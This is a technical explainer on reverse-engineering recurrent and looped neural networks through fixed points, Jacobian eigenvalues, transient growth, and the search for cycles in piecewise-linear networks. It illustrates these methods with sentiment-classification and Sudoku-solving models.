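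Sometimes q is small but not zero. A 100-unit network trained to output the average of the last two pulses had to hold two numbers. It learned a two-dimensional sheet of *slow points* with only two true fixed points, where a designer might have used a plane of fixed points. The state drifted along the sheet, but mapping the drift took runs of 1,000 simulated seconds, while a normal trial lasted about 30.

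Researchers have to choose a speed below which a point is slow enough to linearize around. *JEDI* (2026), a recent application of the method, used a speed tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ for a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for brain recordings. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, object that such thresholds are subjective and that linear approximations are valid near fixed points but not near slow points. Sussillo and Barak had argued that the remaining motion at slow points is negligible on the time scale of the task. Much of this dispute depends on how far ahead one wants to predict. A drift of 0.0001 per iteration hardly matters over 100 iterations, but over 10,000 it could add up to 1.

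### From eigenvalues to time constants

Let Δh be the state's displacement from a fixed point. For small displacements and small inputs,

Δh(t+1) ≈ J Δh(t) + Jₓ x(t)

J is the Jacobian at the fixed point, and Jₓ contains the derivatives of F with respect to the input at that point. The first term carries the old displacement forward, and the second adds the new input's contribution. That contribution becomes JᵏJₓx after k further iterations, and the contributions from different inputs add up.

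A *mode* is a direction along which J only multiplies the displacement by a number, the eigenvalue λ. (A pair of complex eigenvalues belongs to a plane in which J also rotates the state.) After k iterations the factor is λᵏ. Setting |λ|ᵏ equal to e^(−k/τ) gives the mode's time constant:

τ = 1 / |ln|λ||

A decaying mode shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size in τ iterations, where τ is about 100 for λ = 0.99 and 1.4 for λ = 0.5. If |λ| is above one, the mode grows to about 2.7 times its size in τ iterations. The two-feature network without ReLUs has eigenvalues 0.9 ± 0.5i, whose absolute value is 1.03, so its state takes about 34 iterations to grow that much.

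Each mode has a right eigenvector r and a left eigenvector ℓ, which correspond to a feature's direction and reading, respectively. The mode moves the state along r, and the weights in ℓ determine how strongly an input excites the mode. Through this mode, an input x changes the state k iterations later by λᵏ (ℓ · Jₓx) r.

### What the Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees

The usual theoretical support for the method is the Hartman–Grobman theorem, as Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) explain in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*. For a repeated map, the theorem requires that F be smooth near the fixed point, that J be invertible, and that no eigenvalue of J have an absolute value of exactly one. A fixed point that meets the last condition is called *hyperbolic*. If all three conditions hold, then in some neighbourhood of the fixed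 point a continuous, reversible change of coordinates turns the network's trajectories into those of the linear map. Within that neighbourhood, the linear map correctly shows which directions attract the state and which repel it. However, the change of coordinates may bend and stretch the trajectories, so the theorem does not guarantee that the linear map's numerical predictions are accurate.

The theorem also does not give the size of the neighbourhood. Two networks with one feature each, h′ = 0.5h + h³ and h′ = 0.999h + h³, both satisfy the theorem's conditions at h = 0, and in both the linear map predicts that the state shrinks to zero. This is true in the first network from any start within 0.71 of zero, but in the second only within about 0.03. Further out, the cubic term outweighs the linear shrinkage and the state grows. If the eigenvalue λ is exactly one, the linear map does not determine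 whether zero attracts or repels nearby states. Both h′ = h − h³ and h′ = h + h³ have λ = 1 at zero, but a state near zero slowly approaches it under the first and slowly moves away under the second.

The theorem does not apply to a ReLU network if any unit is off at the fixed point, because J then has a row of zeros and is not invertible. The theorem is also unnecessary for ReLU networks, since the linear map is exact until the state crosses into another linear region.

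### A line of fixed points for sentiment

The best-known application to language is *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, by Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019). They trained networks to process a review word by word and classify it as positive or negative. They used four kinds of network (LSTMs, two other gated designs, and plain recurrent networks without gates) and three sets of reviews (Yelp, IMDB and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank). For each kind of network, they found about 500 approximate fixed points.

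In the LSTM trained on Yelp, these points lay along a curve and formed an approximate *line attractor*, a row of fixed points that draws the state in from the sides but hardly moves it along the row. The state's position along the line serves as a running total of the evidence so far. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues started the network from a typical state and gave it no input, the state almost stopped changing within a few iterations.

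The slowest mode at these fixed points had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words. By the end of a review that long, about 84 per cent of the first word's effect on the slowest mode would remain, along with 17 per cent of its effect on each of the next two. Its effect on the faster modes would be gone.

The product Jₓx gives the immediate change in the state caused by a single word. Positive and negative words moved the state in opposite directions, and neutral words had much smaller effects. The slowest mode's left eigenvector separated positive from negative words, and its right eigenvector pointed along the line. The line was aligned with the output weights, so the network in effect adds up positive and negative words.

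The linear map explained this mechanism much better than it predicted states. The map at the nearest fixed point predicted the next state with an error of around 10 per cent. Over many iterations the errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM, so the linearised LSTM's poor performance came from the difficulty of approximating this particular network rather than from the task itself.

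Maheswaranathan and colleagues found nearly the same mechanism in every combination of network and dataset, although a plain network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation. They call this universality surprising, but it seems less so given the accuracy of a bag-of-words model, which adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order. That model scored 93.4 per cent on Yelp, against 95.1 for the LSTM, and beat all four kinds of network on IMDB. If adding up word weights is nearly enough for these tasks, one would expect the networks to learn a similar method.

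Other tasks produce different structures. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) trained networks to sort requests by what the user wants. The state moved outwards to a separate region for each purpose, and the number and kind of fixed points depended on the network's settings and the type of recurrent unit. These results suggest some caution about the claim in a survey, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), that networks trained on the same task converge to dynamically equivalent solutions.

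Line attractors may also not really be lines of fixed points, since, as Marraffa and colleagues point out, tiny changes to a network can destroy a continuous row of them. They re-examined a 100-unit decision-making network that earlier researchers had described as having a line attractor. With the sensory evidence switched off, they found a stable fixed point and a slow curve leading into it. With the evidence on, the curve had two stable fixed points, one for each decision, and an unstable one between them. A nonlinear model of motion along this curve reproduced the network's trajectories with an error of about 3 per cent. For a sentiment network reading 175 words, a slow curve and a true line would be hard to distinguish, but over many thousands of words only the true line would preserve the total.

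### What fixed points miss about "not"

In the linear update, "good" pushes the state by the same amount whatever word came before it. The approximation therefore has no joint effects between words and cannot represent "not good", although the networks can. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) describe how the network uses word order. When they shuffled the words of each Yelp review, their best network's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, to near that of a bag-of-words model.

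The network was a GRU (gated recurrent unit), which is similar to an LSTM. To study a word such as "not", they linearised the network around the state it reaches just after reading the word. This state is not a fixed point, and they linearised only with respect to the next input. They then compared Jₓ at that state with Jₓ on the line attractor. A large difference means that the word changes how the network responds to whatever follows. Among the 10,000 most common words, those with large differences included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as well as less obvious ones such as "zero" and "poisoning".

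Ordinary positive and negative words move the state along the line. Modifier words such as "not" push it off the line, and it takes five to ten iterations to return. Until it does, the words that follow have a different effect. After "not", positive words are less positive and negative words are less negative. Two directions accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in these displacements, with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. Neither was among the two directions along which the state varies most overall, so a plot of those two would have missed them.

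To test whether the network uses these displacements, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the corresponding part of the state at every iteration. Accuracy dropped about as much as when they had shuffled the words, while removing random directions barely changed it. This is much stronger evidence that the network uses the displacements than the fact that the listed words resemble the modifiers linguists would name.

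After a modifier, Jₓ is approximately its value on the line plus three terms, each of which multiplies a fixed matrix by the state's displacement in one direction. These terms captured 98 per cent of the variation in Jₓ. Since Jₓ acts on the next word, each term produces a product of the displacement and the word, which is the kind of joint effect that the mixed second derivative measures. A bag-of-words model with similar terms, and extra weight for words near the beginning and end of a review, scored 95.6 per cent on Yelp, compared with 93.6 for the plain version and 95.8 for the GRU.

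The fixed points still helped explain how long a modifier's effect lasts. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained another GRU on a toy language in which "extremely" doubled the value of the next word and "not" reversed the values of the next four. They linearised the network at fixed points on its line attractor. Removing one very fast mode from the state destroyed the effect of "extremely", and removing a pair of rotating modes destroyed the effect of "not". Explaining negation therefore required two linear approximations at different states, one for what "not" does to the next word and one for how the effect fades.

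### Growth that the eigenvalues do not show

Even an exactly linear network can behave quite differently from what its eigenvalues suggest. Take two features that follow

a′ = 0.5a + 10b
b′ = 0.5b

The matrix has rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), and its only eigenvalue is 0.5, with a time constant of 1.4 iterations. Starting from (0, 1), the first component, a, equals 10k × 0.5^(k−1) after k iterations, and the factor k delays the decay. It is 10 after the first and second iterations, 7.5 after the third, and still 5 after the fourth, when the time constant alone might suggest that everything had nearly vanished. It stays above 1 until the eighth iteration.

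The 10 does not affect the eigenvalue because b influences a but a does not influence b. This *transient growth* ends once b has faded, but a loop that stops after two iterations would produce its output at the peak.

*Transient amplification in balanced neural networks* (2020) attributes such growth to eigenvectors that are not at right angles. If we change the example so that b′ = 0.4b, the matrix has two almost parallel eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (100, −1). The start (0, 1) is 100 times the first minus the second, so two large components nearly cancel. Each iteration multiplies the first component by 0.5 and the second by 0.4. After one iteration, their first coordinates are 50 and −40, which add up to 10.

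Eigenvalues alone don't limit how large the growth can be. Replacing 10 by 1,000 in the example raises the peak to 1,000 and leaves the eigenvalue at 0.5. *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (2018) derives the same proportional relationship for a two-unit network in continuous time when the growth is strong. The growth can also last many steps. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026), which is about training, gives an upper bound that depends on how nearly parallel the eigenvectors are. In its worked case, growth could persist for about 700 steps even though the *spectral radius*, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, is 0.99.

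A better check for one iteration is the largest singular value of J, which is the greatest factor by which J can lengthen any displacement (about 10 in the example). For k iterations, the corresponding check is the largest singular value of Jᵏ.

The two measures differ greatly in at least one trained network. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) analysed a Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that processes a single image for 50 iterations and keeps a memory of its own past activity. Freezing that memory at a given iteration turns the update into an ordinary map, and almost all of these maps had an attracting fixed point. At these fixed points, the median spectral radius was 0.15, which suggests very fast decay, but the median largest singular value was 3.2. Random nudges would have missed the growth, because only a few directions grew and a typical one shrank to about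 0.07 of its length.

### When the local picture predicts

A fixed point belongs to one particular input, so the input has to stay constant or change slowly compared with how fast the state settles. The sentiment networks read a new word at every iteration, but most words move the state only a little. In the Continuous Thought Machine, the image stays constant but the memory changes, which moves the fixed point at every iteration. Suppose the fixed point moves a distance d each time and one update leaves a fraction s of the state's distance to it. If the fixed point keeps moving in roughly the same direction, the state trails the current fixed point by about d/(1 − s) and the previous one by about sd/(1 − s).

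Hannagan measured a typical d of 37 and a typical s of 0.11, compared with the 0.14 that the spectral radius had predicted for s. With these measured values, the formula gives distances of about 42 and 4.6, and the measured averages were 41.4 and 5.9. The linear approximation predicts quite well how closely the state follows the fixed point, but not where the fixed point moves next, which depends mainly on the memory.

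The state also has to stay where the linear term in F is much larger than the omitted terms, which does not always require it to be near the fixed point. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies. Its state circled far from any fixed point, but the eigenvalues at the fixed point inside each circle still gave the right frequency. They could not give the size of the circle, because they described a slowly growing spiral, and only the nonlinear terms stop it from growing. When a state moves among many fixed points, it is also unclear which one to linearize around. Smith and colleagues trained a second network to choose the point and switch between linear maps, because runs based on the nearest fixed point diverged.

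Finally, no eigenvalue should be near one in absolute value, because small errors in such an eigenvalue cause large errors in the predictions for later iterations. Over 100 iterations, a mode with λ = 0.99 shrinks to 37 per cent of its size, while one with λ = 1.01 grows to 270 per cent. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) treats an absolute value of exactly one as a separate case and can derive very little from it. This condition is hard to meet in a network that has to remember something for hundreds of iterations, because such a network needs modes that hardly decay. Each fixed point on the line attractor in the sentiment networks has such a mode.

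## How does feedback between parts of the state change how fast a loop settles?

Near a fixed point, each mode decays at its own rate, but most features take part in several modes. A part of the state that would settle within a few iterations by itself may keep changing for much longer because a slower part keeps affecting it. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) worked out how a slow mode passes its decay rate to the rest of the state, then used the Jacobian at a puzzle's solution to predict the later iterations of two trained networks.

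### Two networks that solve puzzles by looping

Both networks fill in hard Sudoku grids by repeatedly updating a state that covers the whole grid. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters and divides its state in two. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, describe the cycle that it repeats, in which several updates of a low-level state precede one update of a high-level state:

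low ← f_L(low, high + input)
high ← f_H(high, low)

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a model with a high-level and a low-level state, each of which enters the other's update. The paper presents this feedback as a way to stop the network from settling too early. The low-level state almost settles within each cycle, and then the new high-level state makes it change again.

The division into two states does not seem essential, though. Rodrigues and Kang found that a recurrent transformer with a single state solved slightly more Sudoku puzzles than HRM. In HRM, freezing the high-level state near the start lowered cell accuracy by about nine percentage points, while freezing the low-level state barely changed it.

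*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) introduces the other network, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), which has one state and 7 million parameters. It stops when an update changes the state by less than a set amount, so any part of the state that keeps changing can delay the answer.

### Splitting the state in two

Let δ be the state's displacement from a solution, meaning a fixed point that decodes to the correct grid. Park and Rusch pick out the slowest mode and use its left eigenvector to take a reading u of δ. If the mode rotates, u consists of two numbers. The remainder e is what is left of δ after subtracting its component along the left eigenvector (or, for a rotating mode, its component in the corresponding plane). For small displacements, one iteration gives

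u′ = Su
e′ = Ae + Bu

S describes how the slow mode develops, A how the remainder would develop without it, and B how strongly the mode pushes the remainder. The equation for u contains no e because a left eigenvector ℓ satisfies ℓ · Jδ = λ(ℓ · δ) for every δ, so the next reading depends only on the current one. Feedback therefore occurs only within S and within A. The two numbers in a rotating u affect each other, and the features within e can too, but u can affect e without e affecting u. The split comes from the Jacobian, not the architecture, so neither u nor e has to match one of HRM's two named states.

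The remainder contains both its own fading motion and the motion that u forces on it. To separate them, we can look for a matrix P such that w = e − Pu develops without any influence from u. Substituting the two equations gives

w′ = Aw + (AP + B − PS)u

The last term disappears if PS − AP = B. This equation has exactly one solution P as long as A and S have no eigenvalue in common. Then w after t iterations is Aᵗw(0), and adding Pu back gives

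e(t) = Aᵗ(e(0) − Pu(0)) + P Sᵗ u(0)

The term with Aᵗ fades at a rate set by A, but the term with Sᵗ fades only as fast as the slow mode, no matter how quickly A would settle by itself.

### A worked case

Let u and e be single numbers, with A = 0.5, S = −0.9 and B = 1, and start from e = 0 and u = 1. Then P = 1/(−0.9 − 0.5), or about −0.714. The last column of the table shows how a displacement of 1 in e would shrink if u were zero.

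| Iteration | u | e | Decay under A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.900 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.810 | −0.400 | 0.250 |
| 3 | −0.729 | 0.610 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.349 | −0.248 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.122 | −0.087 | 0.000001 |

After ten iterations e is still about −0.25, whereas with A alone only a thousandth of any initial displacement would remain. A displacement takes about 44 iterations to shrink to one per cent of its initial size at a rate of 0.9, but only 7 at a rate of 0.5.

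Weakening the push helps only a little. Halving B halves e at every iteration, but at a rate of 0.9, e reaches any given small size only about seven iterations sooner. The alternating sign doesn't cause the delay. With S = +0.9, successive pushes would add up instead of partly cancelling, so P would be 2.5 and e would be 0.87 after ten iterations.

Park and Rusch prove the general result for a mode whose eigenvalues have absolute value r, when the spectral radius of A is smaller than r. If r is below one, e eventually decays at rate r and takes roughly ln(1/d)/|ln r| iterations to come within a small distance d of zero. If r is exactly one, e stays bounded but never settles. Both conclusions require that B and u(0) are not zero. The slowest mode is expected to set the final rate of a linear system, so the more useful part of the result is P, which gives the size of the slow motion that reaches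 the rest of the state.

### Changing the mode once and letting the network run

To apply this to trained networks, Park and Rusch located solutions with a numerical solver and computed the Jacobian at each. They kept the solutions where the slowest mode oscillates. In FPRM, the mode typically turned by 179.7 degrees per update, so it flipped back and forth along nearly a single line. In HRM, it turned by 3.9 degrees per update, so it traced a slow spiral with about 92 updates per turn.

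Since u is by definition the slowest mode, A can't be slower, so only the size of the gap is a finding. The median difference between r and the spectral radius of A was 0.018 in FPRM and 0.035 in HRM, and the smallest differences were about 0.0002. The same gap matters more when r is close to one. A gap of 0.018 would give time constants of about 50 and 26 iterations if r were 0.98, compared with 4.5 and 4.1 if r were 0.8.

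For the causal test, Park and Rusch let a network run until its state was close enough to the solution for the linear approximation to hold. They then set u once to its full size, half its size or zero, left e exactly as it was, and let the original network continue. If α is the fraction of u that they kept, the predicted difference in e after k more iterations, compared with the run where u was zero, is

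α(P Sᵏ − Aᵏ P) u(0)

This prediction uses only the Jacobian at the solution and the state at the moment of the change. In FPRM, the measured response closely followed the predicted flips, and halving u halved the response. In HRM, the response followed the predicted slow rotation. Removing u also reduced settling time by an amount that agreed with the prediction in both networks, and it left the decoded answer unchanged in FPRM.

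Park and Rusch measure settling time in evaluations of a single layer, because one iteration of FPRM runs 2 layers and one full pass of HRM runs 24. Much of the settling time remains after factoring out the slowest mode. The median settling time fell by about a quarter in FPRM, from 218 to 162 layer evaluations, and by an eighth in HRM, from 768 to 672.

HRM's median of 768 corresponds to 32 passes, but HRM normally runs at most 16, so in ordinary use it would have stopped before the state settled. The delay is a practical drawback for FPRM because its stopping rule depends on the state's movement.

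This is good causal evidence about the last stretch of a run, where the answer is usually already correct, but it may not describe all of FPRM's runs. In *Reasoning on the Simplex*, Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026) ran FPRM's public Sudoku checkpoint on 1,000 puzzles. It solved 89 per cent of them but never stopped at a fixed point. One more full update would still have changed a typical final state by about 3 per cent.

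On one puzzle they also estimated the largest eigenvalues near the stopping point. Several were near −0.98, which would produce the flips that Park and Rusch describe. But the leading pair, −0.13 ± 1.03i, has an absolute value of 1.04, so this mode grows and the theorem doesn't cover it, because the theorem requires r to be at most one. Growth may be common in FPRM, since a rougher probe found it in 75 per cent of 128 puzzles after 8,000 iterations, but that probe can mistake transient growth for a growing mode.

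### Why not simply damp the oscillation?

FPRM already has a way of reducing oscillation, called damping. Instead of moving all the way to F(h), the loop moves a fraction η of the way:

h′ = (1 − η)h + ηF(h)

This leaves the fixed points unchanged and changes each eigenvalue λ to 1 − η + ηλ. With η = 0.5, an eigenvalue of −0.9 becomes 0.05, so the flipping almost vanishes in one iteration. But an eigenvalue of +0.9 becomes 0.95, so that mode takes about twice as long to decay. Movahedi and colleagues prove that a small enough η makes every mode decay near the fixed point if all eigenvalues have real parts below one. FPRM lowers η gradually when the loop stops making progress. On the puzzle that Daulbaev and colleagues examined, an η below 0.966 would have made the growing pair decay, but FPRM stopped while η was still about 0.99.

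Oscillation can be part of how the network finds the answer, so damping it from the beginning can reduce accuracy. Park and Rusch used FPRM's recent updates to estimate the direction along which its state oscillates, then halved the movement along that direction in every later update. When they started before the answer had stabilised, final accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points. Removing a comparable amount of movement along a direction that did not oscillate reduced accuracy by 1.1 points. Damping the oscillation after the answer had stabilised did not reduce accuracy.

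Slow motion is therefore sometimes useful, although the evidence is modest. The 95 per cent interval for the early loss runs from 0.6 to 13.1 points and overlaps the interval for the control. Park and Rusch had to estimate the flipping direction from the updates, so early in a run it may differ from the slow mode at the solution.

Movahedi and colleagues found something similar when they varied damping as a whole. Networks trained without damping solved 87.2 per cent of Sudoku puzzles, and adding it only at inference lowered this to 83.8 per cent. Networks with damping in both training and inference solved 90.3 per cent. These are averages of three runs with standard deviations of 1.4 to 2.7 points, so the differences are uncertain. If they are real, damping does no harm in itself, but a network trained without it may depend on movements that damping removes.

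### A network in which some rotation cannot slow anything down

Park and Rusch's own solution is a new network, the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR). The state of each token, here one cell of the grid, is a list of complex numbers, which have a size and an angle. By design, turning all of a token's numbers by the same angle before an update gives the same result as turning them afterwards. Each token can turn by a different angle, and these turns do not affect the output. To make this possible, the attention step aligns the angles of two tokens before comparing the tokens.

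If u measures such a turn, B is exactly zero, so the turn can go on forever without changing the rest of the state. QRR therefore stops when an update changes almost nothing except these angles. It also has momentum, so each update carries over part of the previous change.

QRR learns its own dynamics, so its symmetry does not turn FPRM's slow mode into a harmless rotation. The symmetry's guarantee covers only the shared rotations, and QRR still has other oscillating modes that can affect the rest of the state. Park and Rusch's measurements, rather than the symmetry, show that QRR has no single mode much slower than the others. Factoring out its leading mode reduced the median settling time only from 138 to 130 layer evaluations.

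They compared the networks on Sudoku, Mini-ARC, and two sets of mazes. In Mini-ARC, the network has to infer a rule from examples on small grids. Every maze in Maze-Unique has only one route, while mazes in Maze-Hard can have several equally short routes.

| | HRM | FPRM | QRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme, % solved | 55.4 | 91.5 | 97.9 |
| Maze-Hard, % solved | 74.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| Maze-Unique, % solved | 51.9 | 94.7 | 97.0 |
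| Mini-ARC, % solved | 56.4 | 57.1 | 62.4 |
| Median layer evaluations to reach a Sudoku solution | 1,032 | 234 | 122 |

On Sudoku, QRR stopped after a median of 27 iterations, compared with 122 for FPRM. When QRR stopped, its answer was wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent for FPRM, although 2 per cent of QRR's runs did not stop within the limit of 35,000 iterations. Each QRR layer takes about one and a half times as long to compute, but the median run took 1.9 seconds, compared with 5.4 for FPRM.

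The symmetry accounts for only part of the improvement. Without momentum, Sudoku accuracy fell to 87.8 per cent. With one common angle for all tokens, accuracy was 91.3 per cent, but the loop never stopped, apparently because the tokens kept turning separately after the answer had settled. Adding momentum to FPRM's block gave an accuracy of only 77.0 per cent.

QRR's lead over FPRM may also be partly luck. Park and Rusch report results from QRR's best checkpoint during training. Their reproduction of FPRM solved 83.7 per cent of the Sudoku puzzles, while the official checkpoint solved 91.5 per cent. Earlier, Movahedi and colleagues had trained FPRM three times with a setting that stops the loop sooner, and the results ranged from 75.1 to 85.0 per cent.

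### When there is no nearby solution

Local derivatives can sometimes predict how long a loop takes even where no fixed point is left. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, trained small looped transformers to decide whether a piece of evidence was positive or negative. In some of them, stronger evidence made the fixed point for the wrong decision merge with a saddle point, and both disappeared. Just beyond that threshold the state still moves slowly through the place where the fixed point used to be. If the evidence exceeds the threshold by ε, crossing takes about

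(π/2) / √(g b ε) iterations

Here g is how strongly the evidence pushes the state along the critical direction, and b is half the second derivative of the update map in that direction. The loop therefore takes twice as long to settle when the evidence is four times closer to the threshold. The formula includes b because the eigenvalue at the threshold is exactly one. In seven networks, the measured times were on average within 1 per cent of the predictions of this formula, which has no fitted quantities.

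Which behaviour a network has depends on its initial weights. Ten networks that differed only in those weights all made every decision correctly, but five had such a merger and one had a rotating pair of eigenvalues that reached an absolute value of one. In the network with the rotating pair, the fixed point remained but stopped attracting the state. Over a range of evidence, the state circled without settling, taking about 42 iterations per turn. The formula for the crossing time does not apply there.

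Park and Rusch's method is more limited because it needs a solution first and describes only states close to it. It leaves out most of the search for an answer, as well as runs that end elsewhere. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) found that HRM can settle at a wrong fixed point. Far from the solution, the Jacobian and its left eigenvectors change from one iteration to the next. A reading u taken with one of these eigenvectors then depends on e at the next iteration, and its later values can't be computed from powers of a single matrix S.

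## What happens when the state moves from one linear region to another?

In a ReLU network, a linear prediction stays exact until the state crosses into another linear region. Predicting a later iteration therefore requires knowing which regions the state will visit and in what order.

### One matrix for each region

Much of the work on this problem uses the piecewise-linear recurrent network, or PLRNN, whose update is

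h(t+1) = A h(t) + W ReLU(h(t)) + c

A is a diagonal matrix that carries part of each unit's value forward, W contains the connections between units, and c is a constant, which can include a steady input. Let S be the set of units that are positive now, and let D_S be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit in S and a 0 for the others. Then ReLU(h) equals D_S h, and the update becomes

h(t+1) = J_S h(t) + c, with J_S = A + W D_S

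J_S is the Jacobian at every state in the region. Now write J(0) for the matrix of the region where the state starts, J(1) for that of the region it occupies one iteration later, and so on. After two iterations the state is J(1)J(0)h(0) + J(1)c + c, and after k iterations it is

h(k) = J(k−1)⋯J(0) h(0) + [I + J(k−1) + J(k−1)J(k−2) + … + J(k−1)⋯J(1)] c

The terms in brackets carry forward the constant added at each iteration. The product in front of h(0) is the same product that gives directed influence, but here it is exact for a change of any size that leaves the sequence of active sets unchanged.

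The difficulty is the number of possible sequences. M units have up to 2^M active sets, or 65,536 for 16 units. Over ten iterations, 16 units allow up to 2^160 sequences, or about 10^48. Most can never occur, because each region's map sends its states into only some of the other regions, but we can't tell from the formula alone which sequences can occur.

### Where the state can settle

A fixed point h* in region S has to satisfy h* = J_S h* + c, so

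h* = (I − J_S)⁻¹ c

The inverse exists unless J_S has an eigenvalue of one, so nearly every region yields a solution. That solution is a fixed point of the network only if it lies in the region that produced it, meaning that the units in S are positive and the others are not. A solution outside its region is a *virtual* fixed point, where the state would stay if that region's map applied everywhere.

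For a cycle of k states, we set h(k) equal to h(0) in the formula for k iterations and solve:

h(0) = (I − J(k−1)⋯J(0))⁻¹ [I + J(k−1) + … + J(k−1)⋯J(1)] c

We then run the network for k iterations from this state and check that the active sets match those we assumed. All k states must differ, since a shorter cycle repeated several times can also solve the equation. The cycle attracts nearby states if every eigenvalue of the product J(k−1)⋯J(0) has an absolute value below one.

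A network with one unit is enough to show all of this. Let it follow

h′ = 0.5h − 2 ReLU(h) + 1

The matrix is the single number −1.5 when the unit is on and 0.5 when it is off. If the unit is off, the fixed point is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, which is virtual because a positive state would turn the unit on. If the unit is on, the fixed point is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4, which is a true fixed point but repels nearby states because −1.5 has magnitude greater than one. For a cycle in which the unit is on and then off, the formula gives a first state of (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.75), or about 0.857, and the next state is about −0.286. These signs match the assumed on-off pattern, and the cycle attracts nearby states because the product of −1.5 and 0.5 is −0.75, which has magnitude less than one.

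Starting from 1, the state goes through −0.5, 0.75, −0.125 and 0.94 as it approaches the cycle. Neither region's linear map shows this cycle on its own, although each is exact within its region. Linearizing at the only true fixed point would predict ever larger swings, and the map for the other region would predict that the state settles at 2.

### Searching without trying every region

Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, introduced a search algorithm called SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed Points), which uses each failed guess to make the next one:

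1. Choose a cycle length k, with k = 1 for a fixed point, and pick k active sets at random.
2. Solve the cycle equation for those sets.
3. Compare the signs of each state in the solution with the active set assumed for it.
4. If they all match and the cycle is new, store it and begin again from a random guess.
5. If they don't, use the active sets that the solution actually has as the next guess and return to step 2. After a fixed number of failures, begin again from a random guess.

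In the one-unit network, guessing "off" gives the virtual fixed point at 2. Since 2 is positive, the next guess is "on", which gives the true fixed point at 0.4.

The solutions need no speed threshold, unlike the slow points found by minimising q. In two-unit networks simple enough to solve by hand, SCYFI found the same boundaries as the algebra for where cycles exist and where they are stable. In such small networks, the number of guesses it needed grew about linearly with cycle length, while the number needed for an exhaustive search grows exponentially. Eisenmann and colleagues also built larger networks around a known fixed point. With weights of a size typical for trained networks, the number of guesses grew roughly with the square of the number of units.

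They then trained a network with 20 ReLU units to reproduce the voltage of a rodent's cortical neuron. SCYFI found an attracting cycle of 39 states that corresponds to the neuron's spikes. There are about 2^780 possible sequences of 39 active sets, so an exhaustive search could not have found it.

A list of cycles from SCYFI may still be incomplete. The search can circle among virtual solutions, so it needs random restarts. With enough restarts it will almost surely find every fixed point and cycle, but this guarantee has little practical use. In a 16-unit network, a search for fixed points needs about 300,000 random starts to have a 99 per cent chance of starting from any particular region at least once, and checking all 65,536 regions would be quicker. Eisenmann and colleagues prove fast convergence only for networks with restricted weights, so the evidence for SCYFI's speed is mainly experimental.

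The list can also change abruptly as the weights change. A fixed point that reaches the border of its region may lose its stability, or meet another fixed point there and disappear with it. If an eigenvalue approaches one, the inverse in the formula grows without limit and the fixed point moves off to infinity. Something like this happened to a cycle during training on the neuron's voltage, when a network that had been producing realistic spikes suddenly diverged. Eisenmann and colleagues prove that the gradient of the training loss becomes infinite at such a point, which helps explain why the loss can jump suddenly when recurrent networks are trained.

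### Fewer regions in low-rank networks

Some networks have far fewer regions to check. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, study networks whose recurrent weight matrix has a low rank R, so that the state moves within an R-dimensional subspace however many units there are. Each unit's threshold cuts this subspace in two. If R is 2, the subspace is a plane and the thresholds are lines, and N lines divide a plane into at most

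1 + N + N(N−1)/2

pieces. Sixteen units can therefore have at most 137 reachable active sets instead of 65,536, and a hundred units at most 5,051 instead of about 10^30. Solving the fixed-point equation in each piece, which takes only R equations, finds every fixed point with certainty.

Pals and colleagues tried this on a rank-2 network that had to remember which of eight directions a brief cue indicated. Over 20 runs, SCYFI generally missed some of the network's 17 fixed points when limited to the same number of matrix inversions as their method. Pals and colleagues acknowledge that SCYFI could be faster on some networks, since its speed depends on the network's dynamics. They also describe combining the two methods so that SCYFI guesses only among the reachable regions.

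The number of pieces grows roughly as N^R, so the exact method is practical only when the rank is very low. At rank 12, a hundred units can have more than 10^15 reachable active sets. The guarantee also covers only fixed points, so a complete search for cycles would still require checking sequences of regions.

### When time is continuous

A PLRNN can switch regions only between iterations. Real neurons and most physical systems change continuously, and measurements often come at irregular intervals. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses J_S h + c as the state's rate of change instead of its next value.

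Within a region, such an equation has an exact solution, a sum of exponentials. The algorithm computes the first moment at which any ReLU unit reaches zero, takes the state at that moment as a new starting point, and continues with the next region's matrix. If it missed a crossing, it would use the wrong matrix from then on. Standard root finders may return a later crossing, so Brändle and colleagues wrote their own.

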